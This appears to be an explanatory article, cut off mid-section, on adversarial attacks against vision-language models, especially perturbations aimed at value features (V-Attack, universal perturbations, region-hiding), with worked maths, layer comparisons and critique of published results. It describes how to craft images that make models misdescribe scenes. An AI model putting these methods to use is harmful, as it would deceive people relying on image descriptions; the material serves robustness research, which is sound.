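# Adversarial attacks on the value features of vision-language models

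## How a vision-language model reads an image, and how small changes mislead it

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and produces text. Given a photograph of a dog on a lawn and the question "What animal is this?", a working VLM answers "a dog". An adversarial attack alters the photograph, usually by amounts too small for a person to notice, so that the model answers incorrectly. It may call the dog a cat, describe the lawn but leave out the dog, or give a caption that fits nothing in the scene.

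Attackers find such alterations by calculation. They pick a quantity that the model computes on its way from pixels to words, and they search for the pixel change that shifts this quantity most. For some attacks the quantity is the probability of certain words in the answer; for others it is the vector by which the model summarizes the image. A more recent group of attacks aims at value features, the vectors inside the model's attention layers that carry content from one part of the image to another. (Papers on the subject also write LVLM, for large vision-language model, or MLLM, for multimodal large language model.)

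### From pixels to words

LLaVA-1.5 is a convenient example. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, built it from three parts: a vision encoder that turns the image into a list of vectors, a projector that converts those vectors into a form the language model accepts, and the language model. *From Pixels to Words* (2026) credits the original LLaVA with making this sequence standard; the InternVL and Qwen-VL families later used the same sequence. LLaVA-1.5 is old, but Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025) observe in *VIP* that researchers still commonly test adversarial attacks on models of its generation.

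LLaVA-1.5's encoder is a vision transformer, a design that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). A vision transformer cuts an image of H by W pixels into squares of P by P pixels, which gives N = HW/P² patches. LLaVA-1.5 uses images of 336 by 336 pixels and patches of 14 by 14, so N is 576, a grid of 24 by 24. With three colour channels, each patch contains 588 numbers. A learned matrix turns these into a vector of 1,024 numbers, and the encoder adds another learned vector that marks the patch's place in the grid. The encoder also puts a class token, an extra vector that belongs to no patch, at the front of the sequence. The token's final state can summarize the whole image.

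All 577 vectors then pass through a stack of blocks. *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) reports 24 blocks in LLaVA-1.5's encoder and 32 layers in the smaller version of its language model. In each encoder block, self-attention first mixes information between positions, and then a small feed-forward network processes each position separately. Both add their result to the existing vector. The vectors that leave a block, one for each square, are the patch features. After a few blocks, attention has mixed some information from the lawn into the patch feature for a square of the dog's ear.

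According to *X-LLaVA* (2024), the encoder outputs 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each, and the projector turns each one into a vector of 5,120 numbers, the same length as the language model's word vectors. The projector in the original LLaVA, described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), was a single matrix; Liu and colleagues replaced it with a small two-layer network. The image vectors go in front of the question, and the language model, Vicuna, generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

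The language model gets all its information about the picture from those 576 vectors, so an attacker who corrupts them doesn't need to alter the language model. The encoder that produces them is CLIP, a public model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) notes that LLaVA keeps CLIP frozen while the projector and language model are trained, so anyone can download a copy of the encoder LLaVA uses.

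The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a newer model with the same three parts, but with a different encoder, SigLIP-2, and a projector that merges each square of four neighbouring features into one. Qwen3-VL also takes features from three levels of the encoder and adds them to the first three layers of the language model. A disturbance midway through the encoder can therefore also reach the language model without passing through the encoder's remaining layers.

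Most current VLMs use a pretrained image encoder, but some do not, as Brown, Hoang and colleagues describe in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026). Kimi K3 trains its encoder from scratch along with the language model, and others, including models from Google's Gemma team and Thinking Machines Lab, feed projected image patches straight into the language model. Brown and colleagues trained matched models of each kind and found that the encoder-free ones did worse on visual understanding at every size, from 0.6 to 6.4 billion parameters. In *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026), Chen, Ni and colleagues also measured a gap, but they extrapolated that it would close at roughly 10²² operations of training compute, far below what flagship models use. Brown and colleagues' largest runs exceeded that figure and still showed a gap, though the two groups counted compute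 differently, and one scored answers to questions while the other scored prediction loss.

This dispute matters less for attacks on value features than one might expect, because an encoder-free model also has attention layers with value vectors. Chen and colleagues found that the early language-model layers in such a model take over much of the encoder's work. But the model has no separate encoder that an attacker could study in isolation.

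### What attention weights and values do

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, gave self-attention the form that nearly all these models use:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The layer multiplies each position's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The matrices Q, K and V contain these vectors, one row per position, and d is the length of a query or key. To update one position, the layer takes the dot product of that position's query with every position's key, including its own, and a large product means a close match.

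The layer then divides the products by √d. If the components of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so vectors with more components tend to give larger scores. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores would push softmax into a region where gradients almost vanish and training stalls. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. The resulting attention weights are positive and add up to 1. Finally, the layer multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds up the results.

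Queries and keys determine how much each position takes from every other, and the values are the information it takes. A layer runs several of these calculations, called heads, in parallel. An encoder the size of LLaVA-1.5's has 16 heads per layer, each with vectors of 64 numbers.

Take an image of only two patches, one showing the dog and one showing grass, and suppose that value vectors have three numbers standing for dog, grass and cat. (Real value vectors carry no such tidy labels.) The dog patch has the value (10, 0, 0) and the grass patch (0, 10, 0). The dog patch's query matches its own key better than the key of the grass, with scores after scaling of 1.39 and 0. Softmax turns these into weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the attention output for the dog patch is

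0.8 × (10, 0, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 10, 0) = (8, 2, 0).

An attacker can target the attention weights. If a change to the image swaps the two scores, the weights become 0.2 and 0.8 and the output becomes (2, 8, 0), which is mostly grass. Both values are unchanged, but the layer has taken most of its content from the wrong place.

Or the attacker can leave the weights alone and go after a value. Let the dog patch's value become (0, 0, 10). The output is now

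0.8 × (0, 0, 10) + 0.2 × (0, 10, 0) = (0, 2, 8).

The layer still draws 80 per cent of its content from the dog patch, but that content now reads "cat".

Reweighting the patches can hide or exaggerate what is in the picture, while changing a value can add something that was never there. Since the weights are positive and sum to 1, any reweighting gives a vector on the line between the two existing values, (10w, 10(1 − w), 0), and no choice of w produces a cat. Shifting the weights by Δw moves the output by Δw times the difference between the values, so it has no effect where two patches hold the same content. The effect of changing a value depends on the patch's weight, so a shift of Δv in the dog patch's value moves the output by 0.8Δv, but the same shift in the grass patch's value moves it by only 0.2Δv. A changed value also affects every position that draws on the patch, whereas a changed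 query affects only the output at its own position.

All this holds within a single layer. Over several layers the routes mix, because the next layer computes its values from outputs that reweighting has altered. An attacker who can change only pixels also cannot change weights or values alone, since a patch's query, key and value all come from the same vector, but can choose which of these changes the search rewards. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues reward both, lowering the attention weights that point at a chosen region and shrinking the region's value vectors. *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) targets values, as does *V-Attack* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which reports that value features retain the content of their own patch better than patch features do.

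### Perturbations, budgets and gradient ascent

An adversarial perturbation δ is a set of small numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, that the attacker adds to an image x to get x + δ. The perturbation budget ε limits how much each colour value can change. Image files usually store colour values on a scale from 0 to 255, and papers write the budget as a fraction of that scale. Kim and colleagues allow 16/255, so a red value of 120 can become anything from 104 to 136. Mei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PA-Attack*, report results at 2/255, which would keep the same value between 118 and 122. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues set no cap in their main experiments. A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing what limit, if any, applied to the perturbation.

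The cap applies to each colour value separately, so every value in the image may change by the full amount. Mathematicians call this an L∞ constraint. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) lists alternatives such as L0, which limits how many values change but not by how much.

Next the attacker needs a score J that rises as the attack nears its goal. In an untargeted attack, J measures how far the model's output is from the correct one. In a targeted attack, J measures how close the output is to one the attacker chose. The attacker then looks for the δ that makes J(x + δ) as large as possible while keeping every entry of δ between −ε and ε.

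Projected gradient ascent does this in rounds. The model is a chain of operations that software can differentiate, so the attacker can compute the gradient of J, which tells how much J would rise or fall if each pixel value rose slightly. In every round the attacker moves each pixel value a small step α in whichever direction raises J, then cuts back any change that has gone over the budget:

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇J), −ε, ε)

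The cutting back is the projection. (Attacks that want to make some quantity small, such as the similarity between the old and new features, run the same procedure on its negative.)

Changes too small to see can make a model mistake a dog for a cat, partly because their effects add up across the image. To a first approximation, J changes by the sum of gᵢδᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient for pixel value i. The best perturbation within the budget gives every δᵢ the full size ε and the same sign as gᵢ, which changes J by ε times the sum of all |gᵢ|. An image of 336 by 336 pixels has 338,688 colour values. If all of them mattered equally, this change would be √338,688, or about 580, times the typical effect of random noise of the same strength, because the effects of random changes mostly cancel while the calculated changes all increase J. The approximation holds only over short distances, so the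 procedure takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient each time.

### Early history

Research on these attacks began about ten years before VLMs such as LLaVA appeared. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues showed that small, calculated changes to an image could fool a classifier, a model that picks one label from a fixed list. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues introduced a method that takes a single gradient step, and Madry and colleagues later made the repeated, projected version a standard test of robustness. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found universal perturbations, fixed patterns that fool a classifier when added to many different images. By 2023 researchers were attacking VLMs built around large language models. Jain and colleagues report that Zhao and colleagues manipulated the answers of several open models without access to their language models, and that Dong and colleagues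 used public encoders to prepare images that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, then misdescribed.

### What the attacker can see

Dong and colleagues could not inspect Bard's internals. Researchers classify attacks by how much of the model the attacker can inspect, because this determines which gradients the attacker can compute. With white-box access, the attacker can see the whole model and follow the gradient from the words of the answer back to the pixels. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit images and questions and read the answers. Grey-box access lies in between.

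Definitions of grey-box access vary. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) applies the term to attackers who know the training data, the architecture without its parameters, or the model's output scores. Mei and colleagues use it for attackers who know only the VLM's vision encoder. Their definition best fits the attacks on value features. It is also realistic because, as they point out, LLaVA, Yi-VL and DeepSeek-VL pair the same type of encoder with different language models.

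When an attacker knows only the encoder, each gradient takes far less computation, because an encoder of LLaVA-1.5's size has about 300 million parameters, while the language model has 7 or 13 billion. An attack that measures the encoder's features also needs no question, because the encoder in such a model computes them before any text comes in. An attack that measures the answer has to fix a question first, and Mei and colleagues write its solution as a separate perturbation for each question.

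In the black-box case, the attacker cannot obtain gradients from the victim model, the one under attack. The attacker can estimate a useful direction from many queries. More often, attackers prepare the perturbation on a surrogate model they can inspect and rely on transfer, meaning that the perturbation also works on a model it was not optimized for. Jain and colleagues sorted 65 published works by access level: 36 assumed black-box access, 16 white-box and 4 grey-box, while 9 mixed several levels. The grey-box count is low partly because some attacks that resemble grey-box ones are labelled black-box. Nie and colleagues, for example, prepare their images on public CLIP-type encoders, much as a grey-box attacker would, but call the attack black-box because they test it on models not used in the optimization.

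### Where the attacker makes the change, and where the search measures it

Descriptions of these attacks tend to merge the question of what the attacker changes with the question of what the score J depends on. The attacker may alter the image's pixels, or may leave the image as it was and alter the model's internal vectors. J can depend on the output words, on the final image embedding (the vector or vectors the encoder uses to summarize the image), or on the value features partway through. These two choices are independent. Every attack in the following table changes only the pixels.

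| What J measures | Parts of the model that the gradient passes through | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of chosen words in the answer | Language model, projector and encoder | Targeted attack as Jain and colleagues define it |
| Distance between the encoder's final features before and after the change | The whole encoder | Mei and colleagues |
| Distance between value features before and after | The encoder up to the chosen middle layers | Kim and colleagues |
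| Match between value features and the words for two objects | The encoder up to the values of its last block | Nie and colleagues |
| Attention weights and size of value vectors in one region | The encoder's early blocks | Brachemi Meftah and colleagues |

The papers' wording obscures where the change is made. Nie and colleagues describe their method as "directly manipulating the disentangled value features", yet their procedure adds δ to the image, clips it to the budget and never edits a value vector directly. Jain and colleagues write that feature-space attacks "aim to directly perturb these joint embeddings", but the works they cite as representation exploits also use altered images. Kim and colleagues state more carefully that their perturbation applies only to input images. The phrase "input-space attack" can also mislead. It covers all five rows of the table if it refers to where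 the change is made, but a reader who takes it to mean the opposite of an attack on features would exclude four of them.

Attacks differ in what they change and how they are scored during the search. A feature-targeted attack changes pixels and computes its score, J, from features inside the model. An output-targeted attack also changes pixels, but computes J from the model's words. A representation-space perturbation changes the model's internal vectors directly. Whatever J measures, researchers normally judge the result by the model's answers. Kim and colleagues, for instance, count an attack as successful when the answer to the altered image differs in meaning from the original or correct answer by more than a set threshold. An attack can therefore score very well on J and still fail if the features it changed don't affect the answer.

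An attacker can upload an altered image to a service they know nothing about, but editing internal vectors requires control of the computer that runs the model. Editing vectors also gives the attacker far more freedom. In the two-patch example, changing the dog patch's value from (10, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 10) takes a single edit. A pixel attacker has to find an image within ε of the original that makes the encoder produce the same value, and such an image may not exist. Changing the pixels also shifts the patch's query and key and the vectors of its neighbours. An experiment in which edited value vectors flip an answer therefore doesn't show whether any permitted image could do the same.

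## What value features contain and which layers matter most

An attacker can score a perturbation by its effect on vectors inside the encoder. Nie and colleagues target the value features of the last attention layer, which they describe as "disentangled", instead of the more obvious patch features. They argue that patch features work poorly for changing one object while leaving the rest of the image alone, because by the end of the encoder each patch feature holds so much information about the whole image that it no longer represents its own square. Their analysis covers only one encoder, CLIP-L/14 at 336 pixels, which LLaVA-1.5 uses.

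### Where the idea came from

The idea was used in semantic segmentation, the task of labelling each part of an image with the thing it shows, before it was used in attacks. CLIP was trained to match whole images with whole captions, and researchers wanted to know whether its vectors also contain information about what is where. They compute a text embedding for each word on a list ("dog", "grass", "sky") and label every patch with the word whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the patch's vector. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. For each class, they divide the area where the prediction and the truth overlap by the area that either of them covers, then average over classes to get the map's score, with 100 being perfect.

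CLIP's final patch features do very badly on this test. In *Extract Free Dense Labels from CLIP*, Zhou, Loy and Dai (2021) replaced them with the value features of the last attention layer. In *SCLIP*, Wang, Mei and Yuille (2023) report that this swap raised the score from 5.7 to 16.7 on COCO-Stuff, a standard collection of labelled photographs. That is still far below the score of about 40 that supervised systems reach, but the swap took no training. *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP* (2026) describes the value-only setup as a widely adopted point of reference.

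Zhou and colleagues had a reason to expect the improvement. CLIP summarizes an image by letting one query, in a vision transformer that of the class token, collect values from all patches. If aᵢ is the attention weight on patch i, vᵢ its value and F the linear layer that follows, the result is

F(Σ aᵢvᵢ) = Σ aᵢF(vᵢ).

Training pushes this sum (plus the class token's earlier state, in a vision transformer) towards the caption's embedding. Each F(vᵢ) is therefore one patch's contribution to what CLIP learned to compare with text. The final patch features aren't used in that comparison, so training didn't make them line up with words.

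### Four differences between patch features and values

Nie and colleagues first plotted attention maps for randomly chosen patches, which show where each patch takes its information from. The attention weights were spread over unrelated parts of the image. Wang and colleagues had seen the same in a smaller CLIP encoder, ViT-B/16, where the maps for quite different patches also looked alike. In one of their examples, CLIP found both the flamingo and the water but swapped their places. They concluded that the encoder extracts the right content and then misplaces it. When they changed only how the last layer computes its attention weights and kept the values, the average score over eight benchmarks rose from 14.1 to 38.2.

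The second difference is in the channels, the individual coordinates of a vector. Nie and colleagues projected the patch features into the space that CLIP shares between images and text, and averaged each channel over the patches. A few channels had much larger averages than the rest, and mostly the same channels stood out in the class token. The distribution across channels was much flatter in the value features.

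Large shared channels make patches hard to tell apart. Suppose one patch has the vector (10, 1, 0) and another has (10, 0, 1), where the first channel holds something about the whole scene and the other two hold local content. Their cosine similarity is 0.99, but it falls to 0 if the first channel is removed.

*ClearCLIP* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) had already found such dominant channels in ViT-B/16 and traced them to the vector entering the last block's attention layer. The layer adds its output to this vector, which is carried forward unchanged by the residual connection. In the segmentation test on COCO-Stuff, the incoming vector alone scored 0.01, the attention output alone scored 11.6, and their sum, which the encoder normally passes on, scored 4.4.

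For the third comparison, Nie and colleagues took over a measure that Lan and colleagues had used, normalized entropy. It treats all the numbers in a layer's feature map as scores and applies softmax to them together:

p_ij = exp(X_ij) / Σ exp(X_mn)

H(X) = −(1 / log N) Σ p_ij log p_ij

Here X_ij is channel j of patch i, the first line sums over every patch and channel, and N is the number of entries, which is 576 × 1,024 = 589,824 for this encoder. H is 1 if all the entries are equal and close to 0 if one entry far exceeds the rest. Nie and colleagues report that the entropy of the patch features drops sharply in the middle layers, while the entropy of the value features stays high throughout. Lan and colleagues had found the same split in ViT-B/16, where entropy falls towards 0 in the residual path but stays near 1 in the attention output. They found no such split in DINO, a vision transformer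 trained without captions, and attributed the split to CLIP's training, which they said favours global information.

Value features also matched text better than patch features in a picture with a dog and a horse. The highest similarity between any patch and the word "dog" was 0.28 for value features and 0.22 for patch features. For "horse" it was 0.33 and 0.25. The similarity maps for value features were also strongest over the right animal, while those for patch features looked chaotic. Nie and colleagues show similar maps for a few other words in their supplement.

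They connect the dominant channels to an earlier finding about vision transformers. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reported that some patches end up with vectors about ten times as long as the others. In the largest DINOv2 model, a successor to DINO trained without captions, these made up 2.37 per cent of tokens. They appeared from around layer 15 of 40, mostly in uniform background areas. Darcet and colleagues then trained linear classifiers on single tokens. The classifiers could recover a patch's position 41.7 per cent of the time from an ordinary token, but only 22.8 per cent of the time from a token with a long vector. They could identify the model of an aircraft in 79.1 per cent of images from a long token, against 17.1 per cent from an ordinary one. The network seems to reuse patches that contain little information to store facts about the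 whole image. When Darcet and colleagues trained models with a few spare tokens, called registers, the long patch vectors disappeared.

OpenCLIP, a public reimplementation of CLIP, has these outliers too. In CLIP-L/14, Nie and colleagues found that tokens with larger norms have larger activations on the same dominant channels.

### How far the values are disentangled

A layer computes its values by normalizing each incoming vector and multiplying it by a fixed matrix. In the last of 24 blocks, the incoming vectors have already been through 23 rounds of attention, so the vector for a patch showing a dog may also contain information about the grass around it. The matrix can weaken some directions and strengthen others, but it has no access to the patch's vector from before the mixing. The values are "disentangled" at most in the sense that the matrix weakens the dominant channels, which gives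 the local content already in the vector more relative weight.

The entropy result is weaker evidence than it looks, because softmax entropy depends on scale. A feature map with four entries, (1, 0, 0, 0), has a normalized entropy of 0.91. Multiplying every entry by ten lowers the entropy to 0.001, although the map's direction, and so its cosine similarity with any word, doesn't change. A map full of zeros has the maximum entropy of 1 and contains no information. Lan and colleagues found that the largest entries on the residual path grow nearly 90-fold between early layers and the last. A layer computes its values only after normalization, which removes most of that growth. Some difference in entropy would therefore appear even if patch features and values held the same local detail, so high entropy doesn't by itself show "richer" semantics.

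Cosine similarity doesn't have this problem, and the text-alignment result holds for many more than a few pictures. Lan and colleagues tested ViT-L/14, an encoder of the same size, on five segmentation datasets. On average, patch features scored 5.4, while the last block's values, with the residual connection and feed-forward network removed, scored 29.1. Removing those two parts and making some change to the attention also helped in OpenCLIP, MetaCLIP and BLIP, so the pattern isn't specific to one set of weights. However, all four models learned from images paired with text, and DINO has a different entropy curve, so the pattern may not hold for every encoder.

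The cause of this damage is less settled. Nie and colleagues attribute it to attention, which mixes distant regions into each patch, while Lan and colleagues attribute it to the residual connection. Lan and colleagues' results support their view for the last block. When they removed that block's residual connection and feed-forward network in ViT-B/16 but kept the ordinary, diffuse attention weights, the average score rose from 12.6 to 27.6. Removing the mixing as well, so that each patch kept only its own value, raised the score only to about 29, so the last layer's attention accounts for little of the damage. Mixing patches that resemble each other raised it to 37.5, so this kind of mixing is useful.

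Most of the analysis by Nie and colleagues is correlational. They found that certain channels are large, that the class token has them too, and that patches with large ones align poorly with words. Two other groups ran interventions. Lan and colleagues deleted the strongest channels from the residual path, which improved segmentation, with the best scores after they removed at least 70 per cent. Shrinking the path by normalizing it worked as well as deleting it. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) traced the long tokens in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 to fewer than ten neurons in the feed-forward network of layer 6. By copying those neurons' highest activation to other patches and setting it to zero elsewhere, they could move the long tokens anywhere in the image, and even arrange them in the shape of a heart. Strong attention to these tokens began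 only after that network had produced them, so attention can't be their source. Jiang and colleagues didn't measure value features in these experiments. The neurons may not explain the wider pattern, because long tokens are only a small share of the total, while Lan and colleagues found the same dominant channels in most patches.

*Visual Instruction Tuning*, the LLaVA paper, compared features from before and after the encoder's last block. LLaVA scored about one percentage point higher on a set of science questions when it used the features from before that block. LLaVA-1.5 likewise gives its projector the output of the second-to-last block, so its language model never receives the last block's values or anything computed from them.

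An attack on those values can still work because the last block computes them from the same vectors that the projector reads, so no value can change unless one of those vectors does. On LLaVA, the attack by Nie and colleagues is therefore in effect an attack on the patch features of block 23, measured after a normalization and multiplication by one matrix. The final patch features are computed after further processing by attention and a feed-forward network. When Nie and colleagues aimed an otherwise identical attack at the final patch features, it did worse. On LLaVA, the extra processing may explain some of the gap, but it can't explain all of it, since attacking values also worked better on models with other encoders.

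### Which part of attention affects the language model most

Values may be a better target than patch features, but they may not be the best target inside an attention layer. Kim and colleagues compared values with queries, keys and attention weights at different depths. Unlike Nie and colleagues, they wanted one fixed pattern that spoils the answer for any image, so it didn't matter to them whether a vector stands for a particular object.

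Their measure, the Representation Robustness (RR) score, takes two steps. First they choose a component c, such as the values in the middle layers, and search for a universal perturbation δ that changes it as much as possible:

δ* = the δ that maximizes the average of 1 − cos(E_c(x), E_c(x + δ)),

where E_c(x) is the component's output for image x. The average runs over 200,000 ImageNet photographs and the chosen layers.

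In the second step they add δ* to test images, ask a question and look at the far end of the VLM. They take the hidden state h in the language model's last layer at the final position of the input, just before the answer begins. The score is the average, over images x and questions p, of

cos(h(x + δ*, p), h(x, p)).

A score of 1 means the state points in the same direction as before, and a lower score means the perturbation has moved it further. Kim and colleagues chose this position because the state there combines the image and the question and determines the first word of the answer.

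For LLaVA-1.5, with a question asking for the main object in 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they obtained these scores:

| Component targeted | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.884 | 0.757 | 0.968 | 0.958 |
| Queries | 0.847 | 0.926 | 0.994 | 0.994 |
| Keys | 0.780 | 0.825 | 0.995 | 0.994 |
| Values | 0.851 | **0.410** | 0.917 | 0.977 |

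Middle-layer values scored far lower than everything else. The gap was even wider on VQAv2, a collection of questions about photographs, where the values scored 0.398 and the next lowest, the keys of the same layers, scored 0.892.

On the other two models, the lead is small or absent. The next table covers only the middle layers. The percentage in brackets is the attack success rate, the share of answers whose meaning changed by more than the set threshold.

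| Middle-layer component | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.757 (88.3%) | 0.839 (67.5%) | 0.900 (80.2%) |
| Queries | 0.926 (35.8%) | 0.730 (92.3%) | 0.872 (92.1%) |
| Keys | 0.825 (48.0%) | 0.739 (91.5%) | 0.878 (90.2%) |
| Values | 0.410 (93.6%) | 0.733 (93.7%) | 0.856 (96.0%) |

Kim and colleagues call value vectors the most susceptible component regardless of the model. Values do have the highest success rate on all three models, but it would be fairer to add that their lead is small on two of them. Values lead by 0.016 on Qwen2.5-VL and beat queries by little more than one percentage point on InstructBLIP. On LLaVA-1.5, an attacker who chose queries instead would do much worse.

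The claim that every component is most vulnerable in the middle layers has exceptions. On LLaVA-1.5, queries and keys are more vulnerable in the early layers. On Qwen2.5-VL, depth hardly matters for values, with scores of 0.889, 0.856 and 0.865 from early to late, and on VQAv2 the late values were slightly ahead of the middle ones.

Kim and colleagues treat the RR score as a reliable stand-in for attack success. Within one model it ranks the targets roughly correctly, but differences in score aren't proportional to differences in success. On LLaVA-1.5, values and attention weights in the middle layers have very different scores, yet their rates of changed answers differ by only about five points. Scores also aren't comparable across models. A score of 0.856 corresponds to a 96 per cent success rate on Qwen2.5-VL, while a score of 0.851 for the early-layer values of LLaVA-1.5 corresponds to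 65.5 per cent.

The oddest result is in the last column of the first table. Targeting the values of every layer moved LLaVA-1.5's state very little and changed only 21.8 per cent of answers, even though it includes the middle layers. Kim and colleagues think that spreading the attack over every layer dilutes it. The search maximizes an average over layers, so it can presumably raise that average by disturbing layers that make little difference to the answer.

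Each cell comes from a perturbation made for that cell, so a high score can mean that the component is robust or only that the search found nothing useful. A perturbation aimed at queries also changes the values. The scores therefore show which quantity is most worth maximizing to disrupt the language model. Kim and colleagues go further and call middle-layer values the "central propagation pathway" for the damage, reasoning that early layers hold local detail, late layers hold summaries, and middle layers combine the detail into summaries. One could test this directly by running the model on an attacked image, restoring the clean values in the middle layers, and checking whether the answer recovers.

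### Early, middle or last layers

Kim and colleagues refined their choice of layers by sliding a window through the encoder, and settled on the ranges in the table below. The other two attacks that involve value features work at quite different depths.

| Attack | Layers targeted | Aim | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brachemi Meftah and colleagues | Block 1 in LLaVA's encoder; blocks 1–24 in that of BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP | Hide one region and keep the rest | One per image |
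| Kim and colleagues | 14–17 in LLaVA-1.5's encoder; 14–28 in InstructBLIP's; 12–21 in Qwen2.5-VL's | Spoil every answer | One for all images |
| Nie and colleagues | Last block | Turn one named object into another | One per image |

Which layers matter depends largely on the attacker's aim. To hide a region, an attacker has to act before attention copies its content to other patches. If the vectors for a lawn already contain information about a dog, blanking the dog's own patches won't remove it. The attacker must also know which vectors belong to the region, which is easiest near the input. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues say the difficulty of identifying these vectors in later layers is why their attack largely fails when they extend it to 32 blocks. They found that patches in BLIP-2's encoder attend mainly to themselves and their neighbours up to about block 24, and more widely after that.

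An attacker who wants to ruin the whole description needs the disturbance to spread widely, and it doesn't matter which patch a vector belongs to. Kim and colleagues could therefore simply measure which layer works best.

Nie and colleagues almost have to use the last block, because their search measures how well a value matches the words "dog" and "cat". CLIP provides a projection into the space it shares with text only at the end of the encoder, and the last block's values feed directly into the vector CLIP compares with captions.

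Some of the disagreement is only in the labels. In InstructBLIP's encoder, the "early" blocks 1–24 and the "middle" layers 14–28 overlap for about ten blocks. In LLaVA's encoder, however, the two groups chose different layers: block 1 and layers 14–17.

The findings conflict more sharply on late values in LLaVA-1.5. Kim and colleagues found them hard to exploit, with an RR score of 0.917 and 36.2 per cent of answers changed, but Nie and colleagues successfully attacked the last block's values in the same model family. Besides targeting different depths, the attacks use different methods. Kim and colleagues use one pattern for all images to push the values in any direction far from the original, whereas Nie and colleagues make a perturbation for each image to push them towards a particular word. Because of these differences, the second attack could easily work on late values even if the first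 does not.

The last block may not be the best layer to attack, even for replacing an object. In their supplement, Nie and colleagues extended the attack to the values of the last four layers. They scored each response 1 if it named the new object, 0 if it still named the old one and 0.5 otherwise. The average caption score rose from 0.554 to 0.64 on LLaVA, from 0.283 to 0.465 on InternVL and from 0.445 to 0.472 on GPT-4o. Some gain is unsurprising on LLaVA, because the three added layers feed into its projector and the last layer does not. That does not explain the larger gain on InternVL, which has a different encoder. Nie and colleagues suggest that deep layers are similar enough for the search to exploit several at once. Testing their objective throughout the encoder, as Kim and colleagues did with their own, would show whether the advantage continues into the middle layers.

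## Replacing one object with another

An attacker may want a VLM to describe a dog on a lawn as a cat on a lawn, with everything else in the picture unchanged. Nie and colleagues call this a local semantic attack. Their method, V-Attack, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2026, needs only the image and two words: a source word for the object to be replaced ("dog") and a target word for its replacement ("cat"). M-Attack, the strongest earlier method in their comparison, needs a second image, because it pulls the altered image's embedding towards that of a target image.

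### From two words to a perturbation

V-Attack searches for its perturbation by projected gradient ascent, like most attacks of this kind. Its novelty is the score J, which it recomputes every round.

Each round takes a random crop of the altered image and enlarges it to full size, so that the perturbation can't depend on exactly where the patch boundaries fall. The crop goes through one or more surrogate encoders, and V-Attack takes the value features from the last attention layer of each. The main experiments used three public CLIP-type encoders as surrogates: ViT-B/16, ViT-B/32 and the much larger ViT-g-14. Nie and colleagues also ran a version with a single surrogate, CLIP-L/14 at 336 pixels, which is LLaVA-1.5's own encoder.

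V-Attack then applies self-attention to the values themselves, a step that Nie and colleagues call self-value enhancement:

Ṽ = softmax(VVᵀ / √d) V

The values replace the queries and keys, so each patch draws mostly on patches with similar content. Suppose three patches have the values (3, 1) for a dog's ear, (3, −1) for its back and (0, 3) for grass. This step changes the ear to (2.98, 0.62), the back to (3.00, −0.61) and the grass to (0.04, 2.97). The ear and back are now closer to each other and have taken almost nothing from the grass. This is close to the mixing that helped Lan and colleagues in segmentation.

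The next step finds the dog. CLIP's text encoder turns the source word into a vector, and V-Attack computes the similarity sᵢ between that vector and each enhanced value ṽᵢ. It sets a threshold halfway between the lowest and the highest similarity in the image,

τ = ½ (min sᵢ + max sᵢ),

and selects every patch with sᵢ above τ. Suppose an image has four patches with similarities of 0.10, 0.14, 0.28 and 0.30. The threshold is (0.10 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.20, so V-Attack selects the last two.

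A threshold that adapts to the image makes sense because CLIP's similarities between patches and words are low even for good matches. In the picture of a dog and a horse, the patch that best matched "dog" had a similarity of only 0.28. A fixed cutoff that works for one surrogate could easily select no patches on another.

However, the rule selects patches even when the object is absent. In a picture without a dog, the four similarities might be 0.10, 0.11, 0.13 and 0.14. The threshold is then 0.12, so V-Attack targets two patches that show something else. The threshold also depends only on the lowest and highest similarities. In the first example, adding a fifth patch with a similarity of 0.50 would raise the threshold to 0.30 and exclude both patches selected before.

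V-Attack repeats the selection on the altered image in every round, so the set of selected patches can change. Suppose the attack has lowered the similarities of the two dog patches to 0.13 and 0.12. The similarities now range from 0.10 to 0.14 and the threshold is 0.12, so the grass patch at 0.14 joins the selection. As the attack succeeds, it may therefore start to target the dog's surroundings.

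The score adds up, over all K surrogates and over the patches selected in each, how much closer a value is to the target word than to the source word:

J = Σₖ Σᵢ [cos(ṽᵢ, target) − cos(ṽᵢ, source)]

If the two selected patches have similarities of 0.21 and 0.22 with "cat" and 0.28 and 0.30 with "dog", J starts at (0.21 − 0.28) + (0.22 − 0.30) = −0.15. If the search raises the similarities with "cat" to 0.30 and 0.31 and lowers those with "dog" to 0.20 and 0.19, J reaches 0.22. If J did not subtract the similarities with "dog", the search could settle on values that match both words, and the VLM might report a dog as well as a cat.

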